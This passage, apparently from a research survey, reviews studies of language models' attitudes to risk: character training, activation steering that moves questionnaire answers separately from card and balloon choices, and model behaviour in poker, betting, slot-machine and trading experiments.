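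The evidence on instruction tuning in Qwen is also weaker than it looks. The paper lists accuracies for seven formulas, and for six of them the base and instruction-tuned versions have the same figure to two decimal places. Two different models are very unlikely to match on that many figures, so someone may have copied a row by mistake.

In the formula that best fits Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's lottery choices, the parameter corresponding to θ is about 3.5, at which an even chance of $20 or $100 is worth only $26. Yet the model's Grable–Lytton score under neutral prompts was 25.6, which indicates an average tolerance for risk. If the fit is right, training the model towards θ = 1 made it much more willing to take risks in lotteries, but its questionnaire score fell slightly, to 24.9.

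Larger models may respond differently to such training because their preferences are already more complex. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that Qwen3 8B stays close to risk-neutral at all stakes, while Claude Opus 5 gives up about 5% of a gamble's value to avoid risk at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% at $10 million. A CRRA formula cannot describe that increase because it keeps the percentage constant across stakes.

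### Training on a description of the character

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) started from a description of risk aversion instead of risky choices. They wrote short first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control", along with a utility formula. They then trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to respond to open-ended decisions the way a copy of the same model would with those statements in its prompt. The models also became more risk-averse when choosing among options with numerical odds, although the training included no such choices.

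For comparison, the researchers trained other copies directly on lottery questions, using DPO and supervised fine-tuning. They then varied the test, for example by replacing percentages with words such as "likely" or by asking the model to act through a software tool. On the two Qwen models, the copies trained on lotteries made the intended cautious choice in 46% to 57% of cases, while the best copies trained on a description did so in 90% and 95%. On Gemma, training on lotteries worked as well as training on a description, or better. When asked to divide a budget freely instead of picking an option, the copies trained on lotteries often repeated their training format and staked the whole budget on the gamble, although they had been trained to be cautious.

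These results suggest that a description can change choices if training also shows the model how to apply it. When Liu and colleagues trained models to prefer suitable statements about risk, the prices the models put on gambles for gains barely changed. Dhoot and colleagues trained their models on worked-out responses to decisions about money, computing resources and other matters, so the models practised acting on the description as well as repeating it.

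## Changing internal activations and measuring both answers and choices

Researchers can also change how a model handles risk without retraining it or rewording its prompt, by altering the numbers it computes while it reads. In October 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues did this to four small open models and measured both their questionnaire answers and their choices. Alterations based on descriptions of bold people made the models describe themselves as bolder, but they played the card and balloon tasks almost as before. Alterations based on the models' own choices in those tasks changed their choices a great deal and hardly affected their self-descriptions.

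### Adding a direction while the model answers

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a series of layers. After each layer, the model represents each token as several thousand numbers, called activations. Activation steering means adding a fixed set of numbers to these activations while the model answers. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes this as a way to change a model's output without changing its trained weights. Steering usually needs less data than further training, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

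For most of their directions, Kocielnik and colleagues followed the same steps:

1. They gave the model two contrasting sets of texts, such as descriptions of thrill-seekers and of people who avoid thrills, and recorded its activations.
2. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations.
3. They scaled the direction to length 1 and measured how much the model's activations normally vary along it.
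4. They added a multiple of the direction to the activations at every token while the model answered a questionnaire item or chose a number of cards.

The last step replaces the activations h with

h + α × σ × v

where v is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the model's normal activations along it, and α is the dose. At α = 1, the main setting, the push is as large as one standard deviation of the model's ordinary variation. The researchers applied it at every second layer in the middle of the model, with a separate v for each layer. They ran each test once with +α and once with −α, and the difference between the two results is the effect of the direction.

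The researchers measure answers and choices in separate sessions but steer the model's activations in the same direction in both. This avoids the earlier trade-off between priming in a shared session and mismatched prompts in separate ones. If a single disposition produced both the answers and the choices, steering it should change both.

The match isn't perfect, because the same push is applied to a different internal state in each session. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, measured how much a question can change that state. They used directions in the activations of eight models to read four states, including impulsivity, during conversations. Asking a model to rate its state from 0 to 9 shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the user's real next message. A question about the length of the model's last reply shifted it just as much. Even where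 the readings and ratings were clearly linked, the reading explained about 2% of the variation in ratings before the rating question and about 14% after it. A self-report therefore seems to depend mostly on a state that the rating question helped to create, and a model playing cards isn't asked that question.

### Two tasks and two questionnaires

The four models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024, and OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B, from late 2025. Each played the cold version of the Columbia Card Task and the single-decision version of the balloon task. For the cards, the researchers read the probability that the model gave to each possible number from 0 to 32, and calculated

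log P(more than 16 cards) − log P(16 cards or fewer)

If the probability of turning over more than half the deck rises from 10% to 50%, this score rises from −2.2 to 0. The balloon score works the same way, but uses half the maximum number of pumps as the threshold. Both scores mainly measure extreme boldness. A model that goes from turning over three cards to eight has become much bolder, but its score will rise only to the extent that it has also become more likely to turn over more than half the deck.

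For self-reports, the models answered the 30-item DOSPERT and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, one item at a time. A model's DOSPERT score compares the probability of the three "likely" answers with that of the three "unlikely" ones. The researchers combined the Big Five answers into a single risk score using a pattern that Nigel Nicholson and colleagues found in people in 2005. The score adds openness and extraversion and subtracts conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism.

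### Four sources of directions

The researchers built directions in nine ways, which they grouped by the kind of material behind them.

| Source | Bold side | Cautious side |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" | "Minimize risk by flipping very few cards" |
| The model's own choices | Rounds in which the model would turn over many cards | Rounds in which it would turn over few |
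| Risk dispositions | Someone who seeks thrills and is easily bored by routine | Someone who avoids thrills and is content with routine |
| Big Five profiles | Someone imaginative, outgoing, careless, cold and calm | Someone conventional, quiet, reliable, kind and anxious |

The task instructions also include statements of intention that the group had used as questionnaire items in June, such as intending to follow a gain-seeking strategy in the card task. The thrill-seeking descriptions cover the four parts of Zuckerman's Sensation Seeking Scale, plus a general tendency to take risks. A second disposition method is based on the six DOSPERT domains. In a third, the model answered everyday questions, such as how it would spend a free afternoon, while playing a bold or a cautious person, and the researchers averaged its activations over the answers.

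To build a direction from a model's own choices, the researchers showed it 32 card rounds with different settings. They ranked the rounds by how many cards the model expected to turn over and compared its activations in the top and bottom halves. This method avoids wording about risk, but a model may turn over more cards in rounds where the deck is more favourable. The direction could therefore represent good odds, or a plan to answer with a large number, more than an appetite for risk.

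### Random directions and the 3.5-SD threshold

Any sufficiently large disturbance will change a model's answers. To find out how much, the researchers pushed each model's activations along eight random directions at the same dose. They repeated this under four system prompts, one empty and three that gave the model an unrelated job such as make-up artist, for a total of 32 effects for each task and questionnaire. They used the standard deviation of these effects, the control SD, as the unit of measurement.

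A direction passed the control if its average effect had the intended sign and was more than 3.5 control SDs from the random average. There were eight random directions, so the threshold comes from the t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, where values beyond ±3.5 occur only 1% of the time. A test against zero would have been much easier to pass, because Kocielnik and colleagues averaged each effect over 20 conditions, varying the system prompt, the layers and how the direction was constructed. With that many conditions, even a change of a fraction of a card could look significant.

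Dividing by the control SD also makes models more comparable. On the card task, effects varied ten times as much in Qwen as in Ministral, and Qwen also reacted more to random pushes. DOSPERT is an exception because a model's reaction to random pushes did little to predict its reaction to meaningful ones, so dividing by the control SD made the differences between models larger. The researchers describe the pooled DOSPERT figures as the weakest in the set.

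### Which directions moved answers and which moved choices

The table counts cells, each of which is one method in one model on one task. The medians are in control SDs.

| Source | Choice cells that cleared the control | Median effect on choices | Median effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 33.4 on DOSPERT, 6.9 on the Big Five |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
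| Risk dispositions | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering directions from risk dispositions and Big Five profiles exceeded the control in 31 of 40 self-report cells but in none of the 40 choice cells. Descriptions that mention gambling and speculative shares did no better on the choices than personality profiles that never mention risk. This difference between self-reports and choices resembles the earlier finding that telling models to be disciplined changed their personality scores but not their card choices. But the steering experiment included descriptions of risk, so a mismatch between the trait and the task is a less convincing explanation here.

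The self-report scores also changed differently from one another. The thrill-seeking direction raised the Big Five risk score in all four models, but it clearly raised the DOSPERT score only in Llama and Ministral, even though DOSPERT is the questionnaire about risky activities. In Qwen and OLMo, it had little effect on the DOSPERT score or lowered it. Some of the Big Five profiles' effect on the Big Five questionnaire may come from shared vocabulary, because the profiles' wording overlaps with some of the items about as much as a direction built from the items themselves does.

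The typical effect on choices was probably slightly positive, even though the count was zero cells out of 40. The medians were 0.7 and 0.4, with 95% intervals of 0.3 to 1.1 and 0.3 to 0.8. We can make a rough comparison with people if we assume that a control SD means the same thing for answers and choices. Frey and colleagues found a correlation of 0.06 between self-reports and choices in people. At that correlation, a change of 6.6 in self-reports would bring a change of 0.4 in choices. A correlation of 0.20 would bring a change of 1.3, which is still far below the threshold of 3.5. The experiment therefore rules out a strong link between self-reports and choices, but a link as weak as the human one could easily exist in these models.

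Raising α in steps from 0.5 to 8 did not reveal an overall effect on choices. The average effect of the trait descriptions stayed between 0 and 1.3 control SDs. From α = 2, pushing Qwen towards a bold disposition instead made it more cautious in the card task. At higher values of α, a few directions made other models bolder, nearly always in the balloon task.

Directions built from a model's own choices changed its choices far more than any others, but almost only in the task they came from. One direction built from balloon choices raised the balloon score by 1.63, enough to raise the probability of a very large number of pumps from 10% to 36%. It raised the card score by only 0.03, which would raise a 10% probability to about 10.3%. Across methods and models, these directions kept only 7% of their effect (95% interval 3% to 13%) on the other task. A general appetite for risk would carry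 over much better, so these directions seem to represent something specific to choosing a number of cards or a number of pumps.

### Cues about quantity

Only the task instructions changed both self-reports and choices. They may have changed a disposition that underlies both, but the effect on choices could also come solely from asking the model for a large number. The instruction to flip as many cards as possible does this, and in both tasks a larger number counts as more risk.

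Earlier research found similar problems. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that steering directions can encode accidental features of the examples, such as whether option A or B usually stood for the desired answer. In many of its datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

Kocielnik and colleagues therefore built 12 extra directions from surface cues. One contrasts "Always turn over many cards" with the same sentence about few cards. Another contrasts choosing a large number with choosing a small one when answering questions such as how many copies to print. Others come from statements about having counted either 47 books or two books, from bare numerals, from the format of a rating question, and from agreeing or disagreeing with questionnaire items. One keeps the count fixed and changes only the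 nouns, to check whether words such as "cards" have an effect by themselves.

The researchers then removed from each steering direction whatever it shared with these cues. In two dimensions, if the steering direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the cue is (1, 0), the removal leaves (0, 0.8), which has no component along the cue. With 12 cues the calculation is

v − (v · q₁) q₁ − … − (v · q₁₂) q₁₂

where the q's are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span the cues. After this, the task instructions kept 32% of their effect on choices (18% to 47%), while directions from the models' own choices kept 74%. All the sources that moved self-reports kept about 65% of that effect.

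Cues about quantity caused most of the loss. Removing only the cues about large numbers of cards and pumps cut the effect of the instructions to 43%, whereas removing the rating format or the fixed-count cue had no effect. In the card task, the plain cue about turning over many cards was about one and a half times as powerful as the command to take maximum risks. A small overlap can also matter a lot. In one comparison, removing 5% of an instruction direction's length removed 59% of its effect.

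The 32% figure comes from an average that gives more weight to the more precisely measured cases. A simple ratio of average effects gives 14%. By that second method, the instructions' remaining effect on choices did not exceed the control at any dose up to 8, but their effect on self-reports still did.

Quantity may be more than a surface cue here. In the card task, a player takes risks by turning over many cards, so removing everything related to large quantities may also remove part of the risk-taking. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that such cues may express part of the intended strategy. They also argue that any cue they missed would only make the remaining 32% too high, so the true gap between words and choices would be wider. That holds for missed cues, but removing genuine risk content would make the figure too low. A variant of the game could separate risk from quantity by asking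 how many cards to leave face down. The riskier answer would then be a smaller number, so an instruction that worked only by favoring large numbers would make the model more cautious.

The quantity cues also changed the risk score on the Big Five personality questionnaire by about as much as many of the steering directions did, although the cues contain nothing about personality. Some items are reverse-scored, so a tendency to give high numbers should partly cancel out. The researchers don't explain why it didn't.

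### Separate directions and shared later steps

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite ways, and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the average absolute value of their cosine is about 0.012.

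In all four models, directions that moved self-reports were nearly perpendicular to those built from the models' own choices. Pairs of directions that moved the same kind of output were much more similar, with an average cosine 0.41 higher than pairs that moved different kinds. A permutation test adds little evidence because there are only 21 ways to assign the labels to two choice-moving and five self-report-moving directions. Every model had the lowest possible p-value, about 0.048.

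Nearly perpendicular directions can still have the same effect. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a search that found hundreds of nearly perpendicular directions that produce the same behaviour. In their own data, directions derived from the task instructions and from the models' own choices both changed card choices, despite having little geometric overlap. The angle between two directions therefore isn't enough to show that a model represents its self-description and its risk-taking separately.

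Removing the overlap between the two sets of directions is a better test. When the researchers removed everything that resembled the self-report directions from the directions that moved choices, 92% to 97% of the effect on choices remained. The task instructions likewise kept their full effect on self-reports after the researchers removed the own-choice directions from them. Because the two sets of directions are largely separate, the researchers could also combine them to move a model's self-reports and choices in opposite ways.

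The separation seems to hold where the push enters the model, but less clearly in the processing that follows. In a second kind of removal, Kocielnik and colleagues left the push unchanged and erased directions from the model's own activations at every layer and token. This tests whether the push depends on those directions to affect the model's answers.

| Effect that remained | Other directions removed from the push | Other directions erased from the model |
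|---|---|---|
| Task instructions on choices | 92% | 61% |
| Own choices on choices | 90–95% | 40% |
| Risk dispositions on self-reports | 72% | 38% |
| Big Five profiles on self-reports | 76% | 32% |

In each row, the "other directions" come from different sources but change the same kind of output. Erasing them from the model caused a far larger loss, so directions that look different at the start apparently depend on some of the same later steps.

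Those steps may have little to do with risk. When the researchers erased the 12 surface cues from the models, steering no longer had any effect on the questionnaires, while erasing 12 random directions left 99% of the effect. Removing the same cues from the push itself had left about 65%. This suggests that the push is mostly made up of something other than surface cues, but has to pass through the part of the model that handles them. A plausible reason is that any internal change has to become a higher or lower number before it can affect a rating. However, erasing the cues also shifted the models' answers without any steering, so it may just have damaged their ability to answer.

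There is one hint that self-reports and choices share steps inside the models. Erasing the own-choice directions cut the task instructions' effect on self-reports to 29% (20% to 38%). Kocielnik and colleagues report this dependence without interpreting it. Both tasks and both questionnaires end in a number, so the dependence could come from shared machinery for producing numbers.

None of the nine methods produced a direction that moved both self-reports and choices without help from cues about quantity. If a model had one internal attitude to risk that fed both, some direction should have done this. The results therefore favour separate representations among the explanations that the group set out for the gap between self-reports and choices. But the methods can find only fixed directions in the middle layers, so they would miss a shared attitude that takes a more complicated form.

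### An earlier experiment on gambles and danger ratings

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) seems at first to show more crossover. In the experiment, Gemma-2-9B made 3,000 choices between gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, the model kept the gamble it preferred and compared it with a new one, so the gambles it kept most often indicated its preferences. The researchers then found the direction in the model's activations that best predicted these preferences.

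Shifting the model's activations along this direction changed its choices in four other gambles, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 versus a certain $3,000, and its ratings, from 1 to 7, of how risky 150 real-life activities are. A direction built by contrasting words such as "danger" and "gamble" with words such as "safety" and "caution" hardly changed the choices. In both experiments, then, words about risk were a poor way to change risky choices.

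The danger ratings measure how dangerous a model thinks an activity is, not how willing it says it is to take the risk. Kocielnik and colleagues used only the risk-taking form of DOSPERT, which doesn't ask for danger ratings, so their own-choice directions might also have changed how dangerous the models thought the activities were. That would be consistent with the result from the lottery-trained copy of Qwen that rated risky activities as less dangerous.

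Zhu and colleagues also applied this direction at different layers for ratings and choices. They picked the layer that worked best for each, which was layer 8 for ratings and layer 39, near the output, for choices. They compared their directions with one another instead of with random ones. The result shows that choices contain information that can also shift judgements of danger, but not that a single change to the activations shifts both ratings and choices.

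### The same texts as ordinary prompts

Few users can change a model's activations, but anyone can write a prompt. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore put the texts behind seven of their methods into system prompts and repeated the measurements. A model's own choices have no equivalent in words, so those methods dropped out. For each text and model, the researchers calculated what share of the change went to choices:

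b / (|b| + |s|)

Here b is the change in the choice score and s is the change in the self-report score. A share of 0.5 means both changed equally, and a negative share means choices moved the wrong way. The scores come from different questions, so equal changes in score are not exactly equal changes in boldness.

| Median share that went to choices | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 0.12 | 0.51 |
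| Risk dispositions and Big Five profiles | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The methods ranked in a similar order under steering and prompting, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Trait descriptions changed self-reports much more than choices in both cases, so this pattern is not specific to steering. The researchers recorded activations at different places in the text for different methods, but the similar results under prompting make it less likely that this difference explains the pattern.

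Trait prompts had much larger effects than steering, though. A prompt typically changed a model's scores 11 times as much as steering did at the main dose. The gap was wider for the thrill-seeking description, where steering had about 6% of the prompt's effect on self-reports and 1% of its effect on choices. Even at the highest dose, these figures reached only 21% and 7%. In all 12 combinations of a trait description and a model, the prompt moved choices in the intended direction, although sometimes only a little. For people who use trait prompts, the finding that trait directions never cleared the control on choices is therefore not evidence that prompts leave choices unchanged.

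Kocielnik and colleagues compared opposite extremes of each trait, as Hartley and colleagues had with GPT-4o, and found small changes in choices and large ones in self-reports. The 2025 card experiment used a weaker contrast, so it could easily have missed changes in choices that small. A share of 0.15 means that self-reports moved nearly six times as much as choices. If a bank told a trading model to be a cautious person and then checked the effect with DOSPERT, it would probably overestimate how much more cautiously the model would trade. The share of 0.51 suggests that an instruction about the trades themselves would work better.

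### How far the results reach

All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial systems. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on those systems because steering requires access to activations, which the companies do not offer. In related work by Martorell and Bianchi, the link between ratings and the state before the question did not get stronger as model size increased from 1 to 27 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that a somewhat larger model would behave the same way, and it concerns moods more than risk.

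The models also had to choose immediately, by giving a single number. A model that reasons before it chooses might describe itself as cautious in its reasoning and then act on that description, and these tests cannot detect such a link. The balloon results are weaker still because the models rarely answered that prompt with a bare number, and valid answers received only about 4% of the total probability. The scores reflect only the choices within that 4%, so a typical written answer might be different. The card task doesn't have this problem, because valid answers received 98% of the probability.

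Training may be able to create the link between choices and self-description that these models lack. Kocielnik and colleagues say that fine-tuning a model on risky choices can lead it to describe itself as risk-seeking, and they suggest that such training strengthens a weak connection between the two. They did not test this, but steering a model before and after training it on lotteries would. If training builds a real connection, a direction taken from the trained model's choices should also change its questionnaire answers, even after cues about large numbers are removed.

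## Risk-taking by agents in poker, investment and other open tasks

In an open task, an agent (a model that acts repeatedly and sees the results) decides how much risk to take as it goes. The experiments so far can't show whether risk-taking in such tasks tracks a model's questionnaire answers, its lottery choices, both or neither, because no one has collected all three from the same model over a long task. They do show that some models consistently play more boldly than others, and that misjudged odds, poor play or the rules of a game can easily be mistaken for a taste for risk.

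### Six models at the poker table

In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em with simulated chips. Each player gets two private cards, and two players must put in small forced bets, called blinds, of 5 and 10 chips. Before any shared cards appear, players can fold, match the highest bet or raise it.

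The researchers used two measures of how models played before the first shared cards were dealt. Participation is the share of all hands in which a model voluntarily put in chips, excluding forced bets. Proactiveness is the share of all hands in which it raised.

The researchers measured each model's usual playing style by filling all six seats with copies of it and running 30 sessions of 100 hands. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered about 18% to 23% of hands and raised in 6% to 15%. GPT-5.4 entered about 45% and raised in 21%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro were in between. The differences between models were larger than the variation between a model's own sessions.

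When the six models played one another, four showed no significant change in their profiles, while GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini more cautious on both measures.

The researchers then raised the larger blind from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200, while every player still started with 1,000. The last two columns of the table show the average change per step, in percentage points.

| Model | Hands won at mixed tables | Change in participation | Change in proactiveness |
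|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1% | +0.26 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.1% | −2.18 | −0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.9% | −3.91 | −2.46 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 18.7% | −4.67 | −2.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.2% | −4.75 | −3.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | −2.28 | −3.72 |

Claude withdrew the most overall, while Gemini hardly changed. GPT-5.4 kept entering many hands, but the share of them in which it raised had fallen by about 11 percentage points by the last step, to roughly half its original level.

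Rong and colleagues interpret withdrawal as caution, but higher blinds also increase the chips lost by folding. A player who folded every hand would lose an average of 2.5 chips per hand at the lowest level and 50 at the highest, so 1,000 chips would last about 400 and 20 hands respectively. Claude may have been protecting its chips or may have overlooked how many it was losing by folding.

In another test, one model started with 500 or 100 chips while its opponents kept 1,000. Most models, especially MiMo, entered fewer hands instead of gambling to catch up. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less when it had 100 chips. Gemini's play again barely changed. The researchers point out that a model can look stable because it has a sound policy or because it does not respond to signals that should matter.

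The two measures also leave out much of the risk, because betting continues after the shared cards appear. Playing against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 entered just over twice as many hands as Gemini, but its average winning hand brought in 413 chips, compared with 28 for Gemini. GPT-5.4 was evidently playing for much bigger pots, a difference that the number of hands entered doesn't reflect.

All the sessions used the same instructions, so the stable profiles show that a model behaves consistently under one prompt. Rewording the prompt would be a harder test. The researchers gave the models neither a risk questionnaire nor a set of lotteries, so the profiles can't be compared with self-reported risk attitudes or lottery choices.

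### A taste for risk or a wrong estimate of the odds

GPT-5.4 may enter so many hands because it tolerates risk, overrates its cards or expects timid opponents to fold. It won 58% of the hands it entered at mixed tables, compared with 40% against copies of itself, so entering many hands may have been good play at the mixed tables. But the published results don't show which model made the most money, because they give the share of hands won and the average size of a win but not the losses.

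Betting theory makes the problem more precise. *KellyBench* (2026), a test of betting over many rounds, draws on a rule from 1956 known as the Kelly criterion. The rule picks the stake that maximises the average logarithm of wealth, which also makes money grow fastest in the long run. This is the choice of a CRRA bettor with θ = 1. For a bet that doubles or loses the stake, a CRRA bettor who puts the chance of winning at p, above one half, should stake this fraction of their money:

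(k − 1) / (k + 1), where k = (p / (1 − p))^(1/θ)

With a 60% chance of winning and θ = 1, k is 1.5 and the stake is 20%. An agent that stakes 60% instead may know the odds and have a θ of about 0.29, close to the typical human figure, or it may have a θ of 1 and wrongly believe that it has an 80% chance of winning. A researcher therefore can't tell from the stake alone whether to correct the agent's attitude to risk or its estimate of the odds.

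The error matters more over many rounds. After 12 wins and 8 losses, $100 grows to about $150 with a stake of 20% each round and shrinks to about $18 with a stake of 60%.

An instruction to maximise reward can also produce reckless bets. Each dollar bet gains 20 cents on average, so betting everything in every round gives the highest average final balance. An agent that did this for 20 rounds would go broke with a probability above 99.99%, and the average would come from the rare case in which it won every bet. The poker prompt avoided this problem because it didn't tell the models to maximise anything, though the models presumably treated winning chips as the goal.

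### Drones, patients and portfolios

A researcher can partly separate appetite from misjudgement by asking an agent how dangerous it thinks the situation is. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* applies this idea to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-Max and Grok 4, as well as to 100 people. Each model completed 100 trials of each of three tasks:

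- flying a drone across a grid with walls and a hidden wind
- watching a simulated patient's vital signs and deciding how urgently the patient needs treatment
- dividing money between three assets of low, medium and high volatility after seeing 60 past price changes for each

In every trial the agent rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted its decision into one of five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). They then fitted a curve E(x), the average category that the agent chooses when it rates the danger at x, with x rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its risk attitude is the average height of that curve:

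attitude = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

If two models both rate a patient's danger at 70 but the second gives the patient a less urgent category, the second counts as bolder. A model that wrongly rates the danger at 30 and treats the patient as low-risk doesn't count as bold for that reason, because the method compares it with other models that also gave a rating of 30.

The table ranks the models from most cautious (1) to boldest (6). The patient and portfolio tasks share a column because they produced the same ranking.

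| Model | Patient and portfolio | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 5 |

The five models other than Grok 4 rank in the same order in all three tasks. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for perfect agreement, is 1.00 for these five (p = 0.017). With Grok 4 included, the ranks in the table give a W of 0.62, which isn't significant at the 5% level.

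The agreement among the other five models is unlikely to be chance, although dropping a model after seeing the results is normally a bad sign. Three random orderings of five models would match completely once in 14,400 times. Even allowing for a free choice of which of the six models to drop, the probability is at most about one in 2,400. The more serious limit is that one of the six models had no consistent attitude, and a single task could not have shown which one.

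Grok 4 was also erratic within tasks. When it gave patients similar danger ratings, it chose its most common category only 66% of the time, compared with 100% for Claude. In the drone task, Qwen3-Max was inconsistent in its danger ratings but not in how it acted on them. Its ratings for identical conditions had a standard deviation of 52% of their average, yet it responded to similar ratings with the same category every time.

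The models' attitudes fell within a narrow part of the human range. The researchers suspect that training from human feedback pulls models towards an average attitude. However, if attitudes follow a bell curve, six people picked at random would also span only about half the range of 100 people. Comparing the models with many random groups of six people would show how much of the narrowing is not explained by the small number of models.

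Some of the measured attitude may still be error. In the drone task, the researchers count moves up and down in windy conditions as cautious corrections and moves to the right as bold progress. But the wind pushes the drone left and right, so moving up or down doesn't correct for it. Such moves help the drone get around walls, and a poor navigator may make more of them. The agent also rates the danger only after the flight, when it can see a record of its collisions, so the rating isn't quite the belief that guided its moves. These problems make the drone results, which include Grok 4's reversal, the weakest of the three.

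In the portfolio task, a danger rating does not measure the return the agent expects. All three assets have the same average growth rate in the simulation, but the agent sees only past prices and may assume that volatile assets have higher returns, as investment textbooks often say. A large holding of the volatile asset could therefore reflect a mistaken belief about returns. For questionnaire items, DOSPERT has an optional form that measures expected benefits.

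The models did not answer a risk questionnaire or a separate set of lotteries. Their danger ratings are more like DOSPERT's risk-perception form than a self-report of willingness to take risks. So the stable order among five models is evidence that their behaviour generalises, but it doesn't show that they could describe it.

### Slot machines and the freedom to bet again

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six smaller models $100 each and a slot machine that paid three times the stake with a probability of 30%. A $10 bet loses 10 − 0.3 × 30 = $1 on average. Two of the models were open (Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and four were commercial (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini). The models could stop at any time, and in half the games they could choose stakes between $5 and $100 instead of always betting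 $10.

Depending on the model, 0% to 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy with the fixed stake and 5% to 72% with free stakes. Every model went bankrupt more often with free stakes, and Llama had the largest increase, from 0.4% to 72.3%.

Lee and colleagues also recorded each bet as a share of the remaining money. After one loss, this share rose by an average of 58% when bets were free and 10% when they were fixed. The researchers call this measure loss chasing, but it can rise even when the bet stays the same. For example, a player who bets $37 of $100, loses and bets $37 again has raised the share by almost 60%. They acknowledge this and say the measure reflects exposure to risk after a loss more than pure escalation.

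To find out which freedom mattered, they gave Llama more choice one step at a time.

| How Llama's stake was set | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% |
| Llama chooses once, up to $70 | 5% |
| Llama chooses again every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Llama chooses again every round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

Nearly all of the difference came from being able to choose again after a loss. But part of the gap may come from the rules. A player who loses a $70 bet has $30 left, which doesn't cover another $70, so a fixed stake may end the game before the money runs out. The comparison also reflects whether the models started betting at all. In a similar experiment with a fixed stake, Llama placed a bet in only 56 of 100 games and Gemma in only 21. The first problem doesn't affect the result for a $10 limit, where freely chosen stakes up to $10 still led to more bankruptcies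 than a fixed stake of $10, averaged over three commercial models.

These bets are hard to explain by any appetite for risk and look more like a failure to stop. A risk-neutral or risk-averse player who knows the odds should not play, because each bet loses money on average. For a single spin, a risk-seeking player under the CRRA formula should stake either nothing or the maximum, since a risk seeker who likes the gamble at all prefers a larger stake. With a limit of $70, GPT-4o mini instead bet about $15 to $20 a round for 17 to 20 rounds, which loses $26 to $40 on average.

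In some versions, the prompt didn't state the probability of winning, so the models may have thought the game was more favourable than it was. An instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed stakes in every model that showed a gap, so at least part of it came from how the models understood their objective.

A second task, which offered a safe exit and three losing gambles, tested the effect of instructions more directly. The bankruptcy rate was 18.6% to 18.8% with a plain prompt or an instruction to maximise reward, but almost 36% when the prompt told models to set their own target. The instruction to maximise reward therefore doesn't explain the bankruptcies in this task. Models that set targets also chose the gamble with the most variable payoff more often, in 38% to 42% of cases compared with 26% to 32%.

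Setting a target can make large risks reasonable. If a player's only aim is to turn $100 into $200 in a losing game, a few big bets give a better chance than many small ones, which let the average loss accumulate. A player with that aim should stop at $200, but in nearly half of the games with self-set targets, the models raised the target during play.

The researchers also steered the two open models' activations along a direction built from bold and cautious bets. This changed how much both models bet. In Gemma, it changed behaviour across tasks in seven of ten combinations, one short of the threshold set in advance. Steering transferred more here than between the card and balloon tasks, perhaps because all three tasks here involved repeated gambling. "Addiction" describes only the models' betting, because these experiments didn't include a risk questionnaire or a separate set of lotteries.

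### Trading agents with a stated risk tolerance

In trading, the stated attitude to risk usually comes from the user. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems the researchers' own laboratory runs. In the newer one, people created agents to trade cryptocurrency derivatives and other contracts at live prices, and set each agent's risk tolerance from 1 to 5. Most accounts held $10,000 of pretend money, and most agents ran on Qwen3.7-Plus.

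A higher risk-tolerance setting increased leverage, which is the size of a position relative to the money backing it. At five times leverage, a 20% fall in price wipes out that money. Each extra level of risk tolerance raised leverage by 0.425 on average, a difference of 1.7 between the lowest and highest levels. When users specified the leverage in their written instructions, the agents followed it closely (rank correlation 0.84).

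How much a trader can lose depends on both leverage and how much the asset's price moves. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed positions into six groups by the asset's volatility over the previous day.

| | Calmest sixth | Most volatile sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Typical hourly price movement | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| Median leverage | 5.0 | 5.0 |
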